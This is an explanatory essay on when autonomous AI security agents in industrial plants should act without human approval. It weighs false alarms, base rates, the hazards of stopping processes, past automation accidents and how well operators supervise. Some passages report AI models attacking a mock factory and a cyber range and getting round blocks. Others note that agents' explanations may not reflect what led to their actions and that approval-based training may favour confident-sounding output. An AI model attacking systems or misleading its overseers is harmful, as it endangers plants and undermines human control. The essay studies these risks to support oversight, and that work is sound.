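A detector that does well in one plant may do much worse in another. The method in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) had an F1 score of 0.83 on SWaT but 0.62 on WADI, where it was still the best method tested. WADI contains only 15 attacks, and three of them change the readings by less than the normal noise. With so few attacks, a detector that catches 13 of 15 could have a true detection rate between about 60% and 98%.

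The most relevant test for the decision rule is *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), a preprint from Argonne National Laboratory in the US. Blakely compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. He fixed the false alarm rate in advance at 0.1%, the same as in the invented plant, and measured how many attacks each detector caught. He altered the recordings to imitate attacks such as a slowly drifting sensor or small set point changes that an operator might plausibly make. At the severity he considered most relevant, the altered values stayed within the range that an ordinary limit alarm allows.

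Long-established statistical methods reached a detection rate of 1.00 on six of the seven kinds of attack in the simulator. Detection rates fell on the real plant's data, by amounts that varied with the detector and the attack, and neural networks did worst. The detectors ranked similarly on both, so a simulator may help an owner choose between products, but how often a detector fired in the simulator did not match how often it fired on the plant's data.

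This is a problem for autonomous response, because whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on the false-positive rate. A threshold set on a simulator to produce one false alarm a day may not do so in the plant. The test is also limited because Blakely added the attacks to recorded data instead of attacking the sodium facility itself, and assumed an attacker who never probes the detector to find out what it misses. A real attacker might do that, and could also provoke false alarms on purpose.

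There is little experience from working plants to fill the gap. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that detectors trained on examples of attacks need more examples than plants can realistically record and label. Detectors trained only on normal operation avoid this problem but are difficult to tune. The researchers suggest that these problems may partly explain why so few plants use such systems.

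An owner can still measure the false-positive rate on site by running the detector for some months without power to act and counting its false alarms. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners similarly tell operators to understand how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and "how the false positives compare to the base rate of true positives." They set no acceptable ratio, which is sensible because the right ratio is different for a block and a shutdown. The agencies also warn that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate, so the owner would have to count again after each major change.

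### When nobody knows the base rate

A plant can measure its false alarm rate by counting because false alarms are common, but real attacks are so rare that its records may contain none. Axelsson admitted that the probabilities in his calculation were subjective. The invented plant's rate of one attack in 100 days is also a guess, and probably too high. The next table changes only the base rate of attacks, with the same detector and costs.

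| Malicious share of events | Time between real attacks | Chance an alarm is real | $200,000 shutdown | $5,000 block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 days | 9% | Pays | Pays |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 days | 1% | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.7 years | 0.1% | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| 1 in 10 million | 27 years | 0.01% | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

A small chemical plant may well belong in the last row. If so, even a cheap and reversible block loses money on average, unless the loss it prevents is much larger than $10 million. The loss may be that large at plants where an attack could cause an explosion.

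An owner who doesn't know the exact base rate can still work out the rate at which an action breaks even and judge whether the true rate is likely to be higher. With these costs, the shutdown is worth it if real attacks come more often than about every 50 days, and the block is worth it if they come more often than about every five and a half years. Many owners could judge whether an attack every 50 days is far too pessimistic, even if few could say whether to expect one every 80 days or every 200.

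The base rate also changes with circumstances. If a government agency warns that a group is attacking a particular make of controller, an owner of those controllers has reason to raise his estimate tenfold for a few weeks, and might let the agent take actions that he would normally forbid. A person needs to make this change and, just as importantly, reverse it afterwards.

Equipment faults are an easier case than attacks because they are more common and maintenance records show how often they occur. If one event in 1,000 were a real fault, about half of the same detector's alarms would be correct, and both actions would be worth taking. The rule therefore often supports autonomous response to faults with a detector that would be far too inaccurate for intrusions.

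### Confidence is not a probability

An agent might report that it is 95% confident the laptop is hostile. In the rule, *p* is a frequency, so this number can be used only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that about 95 of every 100 alarms it reports with 95% confidence turn out to be real. Many anomaly detectors don't produce a probability at all. Their score measures how far a reading lies from what the model predicted, so a high score means only that the reading is unusual.

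A model may also have learned how confident to be from data in which attacks were common. In the SWaT test above, an alarm had a 97.5% chance of being right. An agent that assumed the same figure in a plant where one event in 100,000 is malicious would be overconfident by a factor of about 2,000.

Checking calibration against real attacks would take too long. In the invented plant, collecting 20 real alarms would take about five and a half years, and the supplier would have replaced the model several times by then. It is better not to rely on the agent's own confidence figure where possible. The owner can measure the detection rate with staged attacks and the false-positive rate with ordinary traffic, then combine them with the best available estimate of the base rate. The result will be rough, but it will be clear which part is a guess. The agent's confidence is still useful for deciding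 which alarms a person should look at first.

### Deaths and downtime

So far *C* and *D* have been sums of money. If a wrong shutdown or a missed attack could kill someone, using the formula means putting a price on a death, and many people think that no amount of avoided downtime can justify a death.

Regulators do use such prices. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, values preventing one death at about £1 million in its cost-benefit calculations. HSE stresses that this isn't the value society or a court would put on a real person's life. It also denies that cost-benefit analysis can decide everything. Comparing only costs and benefits puts no upper limit on risk, so a profitable enough process could justify almost any danger to the people who run it.

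Safety engineering deals with this by setting limits first and weighing costs only within them. HSE divides risks into regions according to a person's chance of being killed in a year:

- Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them, the risk is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.
- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask for more unless there are reasonably practicable measures to take.
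- In between, it is tolerable if the owner has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable.

Engineers call the middle region ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". Cost counts there, but the comparison can deliberately favour safety, so that an owner may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For large accidents, HSE proposes a separate criterion, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

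HSE presents these numbers as guidelines and says that they rarely decide a case, because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, for example, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, notes that industry uses the document widely, but its title makes clear that they think industry uses it badly. The agent can have only a share of a worker's limit, because that limit has to cover everything at the plant that might kill her.

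Limits of this kind can rule out an action that the formula would permit. Suppose that each needless stop of a pump has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a technician who works beside the vessel. With one false alarm a day, her risk of being killed over a year would be about 3.6%, or 36 times the limit for workers. To stay within the limit, the risk from each false stop would have to be below about 1 in 365,000, even if nothing else at the plant could hurt her. If an agent acts often, its action must be very safe or its false alarms very few, regardless of how much money it saves.

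Waiting can also kill people, and a limit on the agent's mistakes doesn't prevent those deaths. HSE recognises that reducing one risk often increases another, and asks for a comparison of the two. We can use the formula to compare them without putting a price on life if *C* is the expected deaths from a needless response and *D* is the expected deaths that a fast response prevents in a real attack. If a needless stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one death and an unanswered attack has a 1 in 10 chance, the agent should act when *p* exceeds about 0.1%.

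The usual advice to be cautious under uncertainty doesn't settle such a case, because the owner is uncertain about both the attack and the agent. HSE's framework requires stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, and may put more weight on how bad an accident would be than on how likely it is. That works well when the choice is between running a dangerous process and making it safer, but it gives no clear answer when the worst outcome is a death either way.

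The comparison also adds up deaths regardless of who is at risk, whereas HSE's limits apply to each person separately. If the agent's false stops raised one technician's risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year, HSE would normally require the plant to change the design, even if the agent protected a hundred people living near the site.

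## When the response itself causes the harm

The break-even calculation depends on how much harm a needless response does, and in a plant that harm can be much greater than people used to office networks expect. Taking one machine off the network in a chemical plant can leave the operator without readings, stop equipment that was keeping people safe, or force a restart that is dangerous in itself.

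### Isolating, stopping and restarting

Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. the agent isolates the pump's controller instead of the laptop. That cuts off the intruder, but a programmable logic controller generally keeps running its stored program when it loses its network connection. If he has already slowed the pump, it stays slow. From her screen, the operator can't see the water temperature or speed the pump back up, so somebody has to walk to the vessel and use the local panel, if there is one.

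Stopping equipment can cause heat or pressure to build up. A reaction that gives off heat continues after the cooling pump stops, and if a valve closes downstream of a running compressor, pressure builds up behind the valve. Before engineers stop anything, they work out where the heat and pressure will go.

An agent that mistakenly stops the stirrer in a chemical reactor may do more damage by restarting it two minutes later than it did by stopping it. If raw material is still flowing in while the stirrer is off, unreacted material collects in the vessel. Restarting the stirrer can mix it all at once and release heat much faster than the cooling can remove it.

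Security vendors disagree about how much of this work to automate. Tran, in *Why Ungoverned Autonomous Security Decisions Are a Liability in Critical Infrastructure*, points out that a protection relay can't be restarted mid-cycle and that nobody can roll back a controller change on a production line in seconds. She would limit AI to analysis and have people authorise changes. Her employer, OPSWAT, sells a platform that works this way, so she has an interest in the conclusion, but her examples are ordinary engineering constraints.

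### Processes with and without a quick safe state

A safe state has to be within reach, and the plant has to be able to hold it. Processes differ widely on both counts.

| Process | What a sudden stop leaves | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical press | A still machine | The brake |
| Lift | People stuck between floors, held by the brakes | Ventilation and an alarm line |
| Chemical vessel during a reaction that gives off heat | A reaction that continues | Cooling, and often stirring |
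| Nuclear reactor | Fuel that still gives off heat | Cooling, long after the shutdown |
| Ventilated patient | A person who can't breathe | The ventilator, or someone squeezing a hand-operated bag |
| Aircraft in flight | No safe state until it lands | The flight controls |

An agent that wrongly stops a factory press reduces output, but one that wrongly switches off a ventilator has minutes at most to restart it before the patient suffers lasting harm. An aircraft has nothing that an agent can safely switch off. The danger is less obvious with a nuclear reactor, because it has an automatic shutdown that engineers trust. But the shutdown only ends the chain reaction, and the fuel still needs cooling afterwards.

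Even an uneventful reactor shutdown depends on working equipment. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 13, 2025* (2025) describes a US reactor that tripped that month, with all safety systems responding normally. The plant removed the remaining heat by sending steam through bypass valves to the condenser. If an agent had then isolated the computers that control those valves, it would have interfered with the heat removal that was keeping the reactor in a safe state.

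The same equipment can also belong in different rows at different times. Between batches, the chemical vessel is about as easy to stop as the press. A lift is a safe place to wait unless the building is on fire. An agent therefore needs to know what the process is currently doing as well as what kind of machine is involved.

### A function that trusted one faulty sensor

The best-documented accidents of this kind involve conventional automation and software, not AI agents. They are still useful evidence because in each case a machine took a harmful action without human approval.

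Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which ran on fixed logic. When the nose rose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, explains that a high reading from either of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle was enough to activate MCAS.

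On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots brought it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. It did so more than 20 times in the final six minutes, and the crew didn't fully counter the last few. The crash killed all 189 people on board. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one, MCAS again pushed the nose down, and 157 people died.

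The harm came from repetition as much as from the false reading. The FAA's (2020) review of the aircraft found that each MCAS command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so several commands together could push the nose down further than the pilots could correct with the control column alone. MCAS reset and could activate again whenever a pilot released the switch used to bring the nose up.

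Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It based that rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it at once. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but didn't reproduce the sensor fault. On the real flights, that fault also made the control column vibrate and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude.

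The FAA required four main changes to the design. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and stops before the pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft. Safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system can also no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The first three changes would translate easily into rules requiring the pump agent to have independent evidence, act only once per incident, and keep the total effect of its actions under a cap. The fourth is more demanding because it would rule out letting the agent slow the pump on the expectation that an operator will notice and reverse a mistake in time.

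MCAS also shows how much the choice of action matters. The F-16's system for avoiding ground collisions takes control from the pilot too, but it normally makes the aircraft climb. MCAS pushed the nose down shortly after takeoff, when the aircraft had little height to lose.

### A reactor shutdown that began on an office computer

On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically and stayed down for 48 hours after an engineer updated the software on one computer. Krebs (2008), in a Washington Post article archived by Information Security News, reported that the computer was on the plant's business network and monitored chemical and diagnostic data from a control system, and that the update was meant to synchronise data between the two systems. When the computer rebooted, it reset the control system's data, and safety systems misread the missing data.

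The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) records that the reactor actually lost its supply of feedwater, the water that replaces what boils away as steam. The reactor shut down from full power when the water level fell to 3 inches above the instruments' zero mark. Emergency systems started when the level reached 35 inches below zero. It fell to about 60 inches below zero, roughly 90 inches above the top of the fuel, before those systems restored it. The flow from one of them fluctuated until the operators took manual control of it.

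The log lists no cause for the loss of water, which the plant was still investigating, and doesn't mention the update. The two accounts are consistent if the reset data led the control system to cut the water supply. In that case, the safety system responded correctly to a real danger that the software update had created.

At Hatch, rebooting an office computer seems to have affected a reactor because data flowed from that computer into a control system. Yet such a reboot looks like one of the mildest things a security agent could do. An engineer who lists only the machines an agent can command would miss this kind of data connection, so the list should also include every system that relies on data from those machines.

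### Protection that spread the disturbance

Generators commonly disconnect themselves from the grid when the voltage gets too high, because high voltage can damage them. This fixed rule protects the generator, but it can harm the grid if the generator was helping to hold the voltage down.

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power when many generators disconnected within seconds of each other. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the investigating panel's findings in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The voltage was already rising quickly when 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed within a second by 928 megawatts across several provinces. Each loss left less equipment absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical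 flow that operators adjust to control voltage, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

Those three losses totaled about 2,000 megawatts, or 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain then lost, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost power. Grid operators needed 12 hours to restore supply in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

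As a second step to save the grid, automatic defences cut off customers to balance supply and demand, which is the usual remedy when too little generation remains. This didn't stop the blackout because the underlying problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers leaves lines lightly loaded, which tends to push the voltage up.

Some of the generators probably should have stayed connected. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by 'overvoltage' and 'chain reaction' says Spain* reports that the Spanish government's inquiry ruled out a cyberattack and found that some disconnections were "apparently improper". ENTSO-E's panel found many protection settings that didn't meet the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs, but stressed that no single cause explains the blackout. Spain allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so the highest permitted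 voltage was close to the level at which generators disconnect.

Owners of AI agents could recreate this problem by giving every site the same cautious rule. If a hundred solar farms each run an agent that disconnects the farm at the first sign of an intrusion, one false warning that reaches them all could take more generation offline than the grid can spare. Each owner could test their agent thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the danger arises only when many farms disconnect at once.

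### A security update that crashed the computers it protected

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where it can watch for attacks and block them. Between full releases, the company sends small data files that describe new attack techniques. A file sent on 19 July 2024 crashed the computers that loaded it. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

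CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file made the software try to read a 21st input when only 20 existed, and the software didn't check for that. It hadn't detected an attack or misread a sensor. A separate checking program should have caught the bad file before release, but it also had a bug. CrowdStrike distinguishes these files from the AI models in its product, so this was a conventional software failure.

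CrowdStrike had reason to expect the file to work because it had stress-tested this type of file in March and released four others without trouble, but none of that tested the new file's content. The company normally released full versions of its software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent these smaller files without either protection to respond quickly to new threats. Afterwards, it promised to release them in stages too, starting with a small group of computers.

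CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the affected software was running again ten days later. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* detected downtime at 759 US hospitals by measuring which of their services stopped responding over the internet. Nearly 1,100 services were disrupted, though 58.5% of them were non-clinical or could not be classified. Such measurements can't show how many patients were harmed.

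A supplier that updates the model inside a security agent at every customer's plant could repeat this error, even if the previous model had worked reliably for a long time. A plant can protect itself by updating its machines in stages. This leaves some machines exposed to the newest attacks for longer, but a plant that updates them all at once has no unaffected machines to fall back on if the update is faulty.

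### Provoking the response

All four cases were accidents, but an intruder could cause a harmful response on purpose. If containing an attack means halting production, an intruder can stop the plant without knowing how to damage it, by triggering the containment. Benjamin Bachmann, who directs information security at the industrial services company Bilfinger, described this risk and called such a defence "a free denial-of-service button" in a July 2026 interview, Help Net Security's *The air gap is a myth and other OT security truths*.

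A more accurate detector doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an intruder who knows nothing about chemistry sends clumsy commands to the pump controller, expecting the agent to notice and shut down the plant. Even if the agent is certain that the intrusion is real, shutting down is a mistake if the intruder could have done little other damage, because the shutdown costs far more than the damage it prevents. In the invented plant of the previous section, a shutdown cost $200,000. An intruder who triggered one a week would cost the owner $10.4 million a year, slightly more than the $10 million attack that the shutdown was supposed to stop.

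The agent's response could cause physical harm, which is a greater worry than the financial loss. If the agent stopped the cooling pump whenever it detected signs of intrusion, an intruder could overheat the vessel by producing those signs, without ever gaining control of the pump.

Bachmann was talking about security teams and didn't mention AI agents. People can fall for the same trick, so requiring approval helps only if the person approving recognises it. An agent is probably more exposed, because an intruder who buys a copy of the product can practise on it until he knows what sets it off. Tran describes a related danger, in which an intruder takes over the security platform and uses its authority across every connected site. Protecting the platform's passwords would help against that but not against provocation, because a provoked agent is still working as its owner intended.

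### Isolation plans agreed in advance

Bachmann wants security staff and engineers to settle their argument before an incident. At Bilfinger, people who understand the process make decisions about the plant, and his team makes those about the network. Where a network decision would affect the plant, they agree beforehand which zone to isolate, under which conditions and at what cost per hour. They write the plan down and practise it. He wants containment to cost little enough that nobody has to choose between safety, production and defence.

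At the chemical works, the engineers might find that disconnecting the office network from the control network costs only $300 an hour, because the vessels keep running and only the delivery schedule stops updating. They could let the agent do that on its own after one strong alarm. Disconnecting the operator's screens from the pump controllers may be dangerous during a reaction, so the plan could permit it only when the vessels are empty or when a technician is at the local panel, reading out the temperature by radio. A person would have to confirm that the technician is there.

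Practice matters because drawings of old plants are often wrong. Staff can disconnect the office network at a quiet time, with engineers watching, and see what else stops. A drill like this might have found the connection at Hatch.

The plan should also cover recovery after isolation. Bachmann's teams rehearse restarting the operation rather than restoring files, and keep tested copies of controller settings offline. He also values being able to run safely at partial capacity while staff clean up the rest of the network. He says criminals base their ransom demands on what downtime costs the victim, so a plant that can keep half its vessels running has less reason to pay.

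This advice comes from one practitioner's experience, and the interview gives no figures on how well it works. It is also easier to follow where the network already has separate zones. In an old plant where everything shares one network, the only available isolation point may be one that cuts off the operator's view of the process, and the owner would have to buy new equipment before a useful plan could be agreed. Engineers also have to revise the plan whenever the process changes, or the agent will follow an outdated one.

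### When the response comes too late

The 737 MAX accidents also show what can happen when nobody isolates a faulty system in time. On the flight just before Lion Air 610, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. After several unwanted nose-down movements, the captain used two switches to cut power to the motor that moves the stabilizer. He switched the power back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut it again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed. The crew of Lion Air 610 countered the movements one at a time until the aircraft crashed.

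Using the right switch may not be enough if it is used too late. The Ethiopian pilots appear to have cut the power after the second movement, but the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The flight data suggest that the power came back on about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS moved the stabilizer again. Cutting the power prevented further commands but did not undo the earlier ones. Similarly, isolating the pump controller would stop the intruder but leave the pump running slowly.

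The Iberian blackout is the clearest case against waiting for people. Spain's grid has shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage. Operators connect and disconnect them by hand, and had disconnected some earlier that day when oscillations made the voltage too low. At 12:32, as the voltage climbed, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. ENTSO-E's panel found that manual switching was too slow to connect the rest in time.

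It is unclear whether faster switching would have prevented the blackout, because the panel blamed a combination of factors. But the delay contributed to it, during the same minute that automatic disconnections were making the situation worse. The case therefore supports faster automatic action for some equipment and better settings for the rest.

It gives less support to AI agents, because a fixed rule is enough to connect a coil when the voltage gets too high. ENTSO-E's panel recommends updating the grid's automatic defences to handle fast voltage changes and reviewing the settings at which generators disconnect. Both changes would keep the automation and require engineers to coordinate it across the whole grid.

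## Whether people can decide in time and supervise well

Spain's grid operators had less than a minute to connect their coils by hand, which wasn't enough. An operator who has to approve an agent's response may have much more time, or none. She has to notice the alarm, understand it, consult anyone whose agreement she needs, and act. Human approval works only if she can finish these steps before the harm occurs and her judgement is better than the agent's.

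### Time to harm and time to decide

People can act very quickly when they have nothing to work out. On 1 July 2002 the pilot of a cargo Boeing heard an automated order to descend, and about two seconds later he switched off the autopilot and pushed the nose down, according to the German accident investigators' report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). The plane still collided with another aircraft, because that one was descending too. The pilot had trained to follow such an order and didn't have to weigh evidence or ask anyone's permission.

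Security teams usually take far longer. *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner, 2026), an article in the consultancy Booz Allen's magazine, describes a simulated attack in which AI software gained control of a whole network domain in six minutes. The defenders took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval. These figures come from research for a product that Booz Allen sells, and they seem to describe an office network. Most of the 45 minutes probably went on passing the alert to someone with the authority to decide, since the approval itself takes little time. A plant could save much of that time by letting the night operator approve a block herself.

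It's harder to shorten the time an operator needs to understand what is happening. A researcher at PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, says that a small step in a long attack might take the lab's AI tool a millisecond but a person several minutes. An operator who has to follow ten such steps to judge an alarm may need an hour, even if she can approve the response without asking anyone else.

| Event | Time before harm | What a person can do in that time |
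|---|---|---|
| A short circuit on a power line | Milliseconds | Nothing |
| Voltage running away across a grid, as in Spain in 2025 | Under a minute | One rehearsed action, if the controls are at hand |
| A vessel overheating after its cooling fails | A minute or two in a fast reaction | One or two rehearsed actions |
| An intruder moving quickly towards the controllers | Perhaps a quarter of an hour | Read the alarm, make a phone call, approve a block |
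| An intruder working through a well-defended network | Hours to days | Wake a specialist, investigate, agree on a plan |

Nobody seriously proposes human approval for the top row, where protection relays already act alone. The real disagreement is about the middle rows.

The table shows the most time a person could have. The actual time is often shorter because the alarm comes partway through the event. If an intruder needs three days to do damage and the agent detects him ten minutes before he succeeds, the operator has ten minutes. Detecting events earlier can therefore help people stay in control as much as deciding faster.

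### Sixteen minutes to the control zone

In October 2026 Booz Allen published the results of a test in which advanced AI models attacked a mock factory the company had built in an isolated laboratory. The factory had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models achieved all eight objectives the company set. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that in one run a model went from breaching the network's perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. It concludes that this leaves a defender working at human speed almost no time to step in.

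That conclusion seems too strong, because the 16 minutes end when the model starts acting in the control zone, not when it does damage. At the chemical works, an intruder who got that far would still have to find the right pump and slow it, and the vessel would then take time to heat up.

The test also had limits that make the figure hard to apply elsewhere. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, points out that Booz Allen chose both the objectives and the environment and didn't name the models, and that only independent replication could show how widely the results apply. People approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect, so a real attacker, who wouldn't have to stop for approval, might be faster. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek report on the study, calls the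 findings preliminary.

AI models took much longer in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a hardened network for a fictional research company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of their target part of the network in every completed run. The median time was 15.4 hours for the newer model and 42.6 hours for the older one. The test used an office network with automated protection on its computers but nobody responding to alerts, so these times are for an uninterrupted attack. At these median times, a security team would have had at least one full shift to notice the attack.

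The two tests used different networks, starting points and goals, so the gap between 16 minutes and 15 hours doesn't measure how good the models were. The defences probably explain much of it. Firewalls and divisions between parts of the network slowed or stopped some of the models' actions in Booz Allen's test too. A plant owner can therefore give operators more time by strengthening the network, though this benefit may not last as models improve. An earlier OpenAI model failed AISI's test every time, and the newest one took about a third as long as the model before it.

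The time an attacker spends developing an attack doesn't give defenders longer to respond if he can do the work before he touches the plant. Researchers at the security company Forescout spent eight hours and 32 minutes adapting a known attack from one controller to another with the help of AI, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. The AI needed a lot of expert help. But an attacker who buys the same controller can do this work at home.

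Even if a real intruder could match the 16 minutes, a night operator would have time to read the alarm, check the work schedule, phone the contractor and block the laptop, provided the alarm came early and she had the authority to decide alone. She wouldn't have time to wake a specialist and wait for him to log in, or to go through a 45-minute approval process. The test is therefore a better argument against long chains of approval than against asking a person at all.

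### Buying time with a holding action

When a person can't decide in time, the agent may be able to delay the harm without making the main decision for her. Suppose an intruder will start to endanger the vessel 16 minutes after the alarm, and the operator needs 25 minutes to reach the contractor and be sure. If the agent immediately blocks the laptop for ten minutes, the deadline moves to 26 minutes, and she can still decide what to do about the intruder.

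A holding action doesn't have to be right very often, because a mistaken one does little harm. In the hypothetical plant, a brief block was worthwhile even when only one alarm in 2,000 was real.

Medairy and Turner propose something like the permission table for security teams. Software would quarantine suspicious files on its own, but would revoke a user's passwords only after one person had confirmed. People would still make the high-risk decisions, working them out in advance rather than improvising under pressure. The proposal comes from a vendor, and no trial supports it.

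The block gives people ten minutes to decide only if it stops the intruder for that long. In Booz Allen's test, models that met an obstacle often switched methods or found another route, so a block on one laptop might delay a capable attacker by only two minutes. A person also has to respond before the block expires. If the agent only records the block in a log that no one reads until morning, the intruder will carry on. The agent should therefore alert a person as soon as it blocks the laptop, and keep alerting them until they answer.

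Some processes have no obvious holding action. Extra cooling may work for a reaction that gives off heat, but too much can slow the reaction and let unreacted material build up. Engineers would have to work out the right amount beforehand, and if they can, a fixed rule could probably apply it without an agent.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Having enough time doesn't guarantee a good decision. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder. Engineers automate the parts they understand and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen, and operators lose their skills when they no longer run the process. When the machine fails, the process is probably in an unusual state that takes more skill than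 usual to handle. In "AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop", Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) see the same irony in AI agents, because a more capable agent leaves its overseer less prepared to step in.

Experiments suggest that people may supervise automation poorly when they have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and asked them to catch any faults the system missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching these faults than people whose system's reliability varied between high and low. People who had only the gauges to watch did well. An operator on a night shift also has other work to do, so she may find a steadily reliable agent harder to supervise than an erratic one.

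Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on how much of a task a machine took over. With more automation, people generally did better and had less work while the machine functioned properly. When it failed, they did worse and knew less about what was going on. These problems were most likely when the machine selected the action as well as analysing information.

That result raises a concern about the usual form of human approval, in which the agent recommends a response and waits for the operator to agree. Because the agent has already chosen the action, the operator may be less able to catch a mistake than if it had shown her only the odd commands and the falling flow. The evidence comes from controlled experiments with conventional automation, and nobody knows how large the effect would be with an AI agent in a plant. Still, an owner who wants operators to judge for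 themselves has a reason to have the agent present its evidence before its advice.

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's advice, leads to two kinds of error. The operator may approve a block that she would have recognized as a mistake if she had checked the work schedule, or she may overlook the falling flow of cooling water because the agent hasn't raised an alarm. An approval step can help only with the first, since an agent that misses an attack sends no approval request.

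### Approving an agent's requests

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities people need to do it. An agent's explanation may not reflect what led to its action, so the overseer has to read it critically. But if the agent asks for permission at every step, people stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue.

Research on experienced programmers who oversee coding agents found that the programmers took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An operator who approves a block because the agent's summary reads well takes the same kind of shortcut.

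The paper also describes a feedback loop that could make agents harder to supervise. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on whether users approve of what they do. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that write that way, and the next overseer will find it harder to spot a mistake. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't claim to have observed it in a deployed agent. It is still a reason to be cautious about an agent's record, because 300 approvals in a row may mean that the agent was right every time or that the operators stopped checking.

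*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on others' research, with no new experiment. Much of its evidence about agents comes from programmers, some of it self-reported. A programmer may face far more requests in a day than a plant operator. If the plant's agent requests approval only once a week, the operator is more likely to be out of practice than tired of approving. A detector that often raises false alarms could leave her with both problems.

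Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent carries out a plan that the user has to follow as it happens. They add that agents improve faster than people can adjust. That seems right for an agent that a supplier updates every few months. It's less convincing for a narrow agent that can only block one connection, because an operator could learn how it behaves fairly well.

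#### How good the operator's judgement has to be

The invented plant gives a rough idea of how good the operator's judgement has to be. About one alarm in 100 was real there, and a shutdown was worth ordering only if the chance of a real attack was at least about 2%. If the operator can decide before any damage is done, a shutdown she approves is worthwhile when she is slightly more than twice as likely to approve one for a real alarm as for a false one.

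An alert operator might approve 90% of real alarms and 10% of false ones. About 8% of the alarms she approved would then be real, which is well above the threshold. A tired operator might approve 95% of real alarms and 60% of false ones. Only about 1.5% of the alarms she approved would be real, and the plant would lose less money if it never shut down on an alarm. But she would miss fewer attacks than the alert operator, so the plant's owner would think she was doing better unless he also counted the false alarms each operator approved.

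To tell real alarms from false ones, the operator needs to know something the agent doesn't. In *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts, mostly senior managers, who wanted people to remain responsible for taking the organisation's circumstances into account in final decisions. At the chemical works, the operator might know that the contractor moved his job to tonight because his van broke down.

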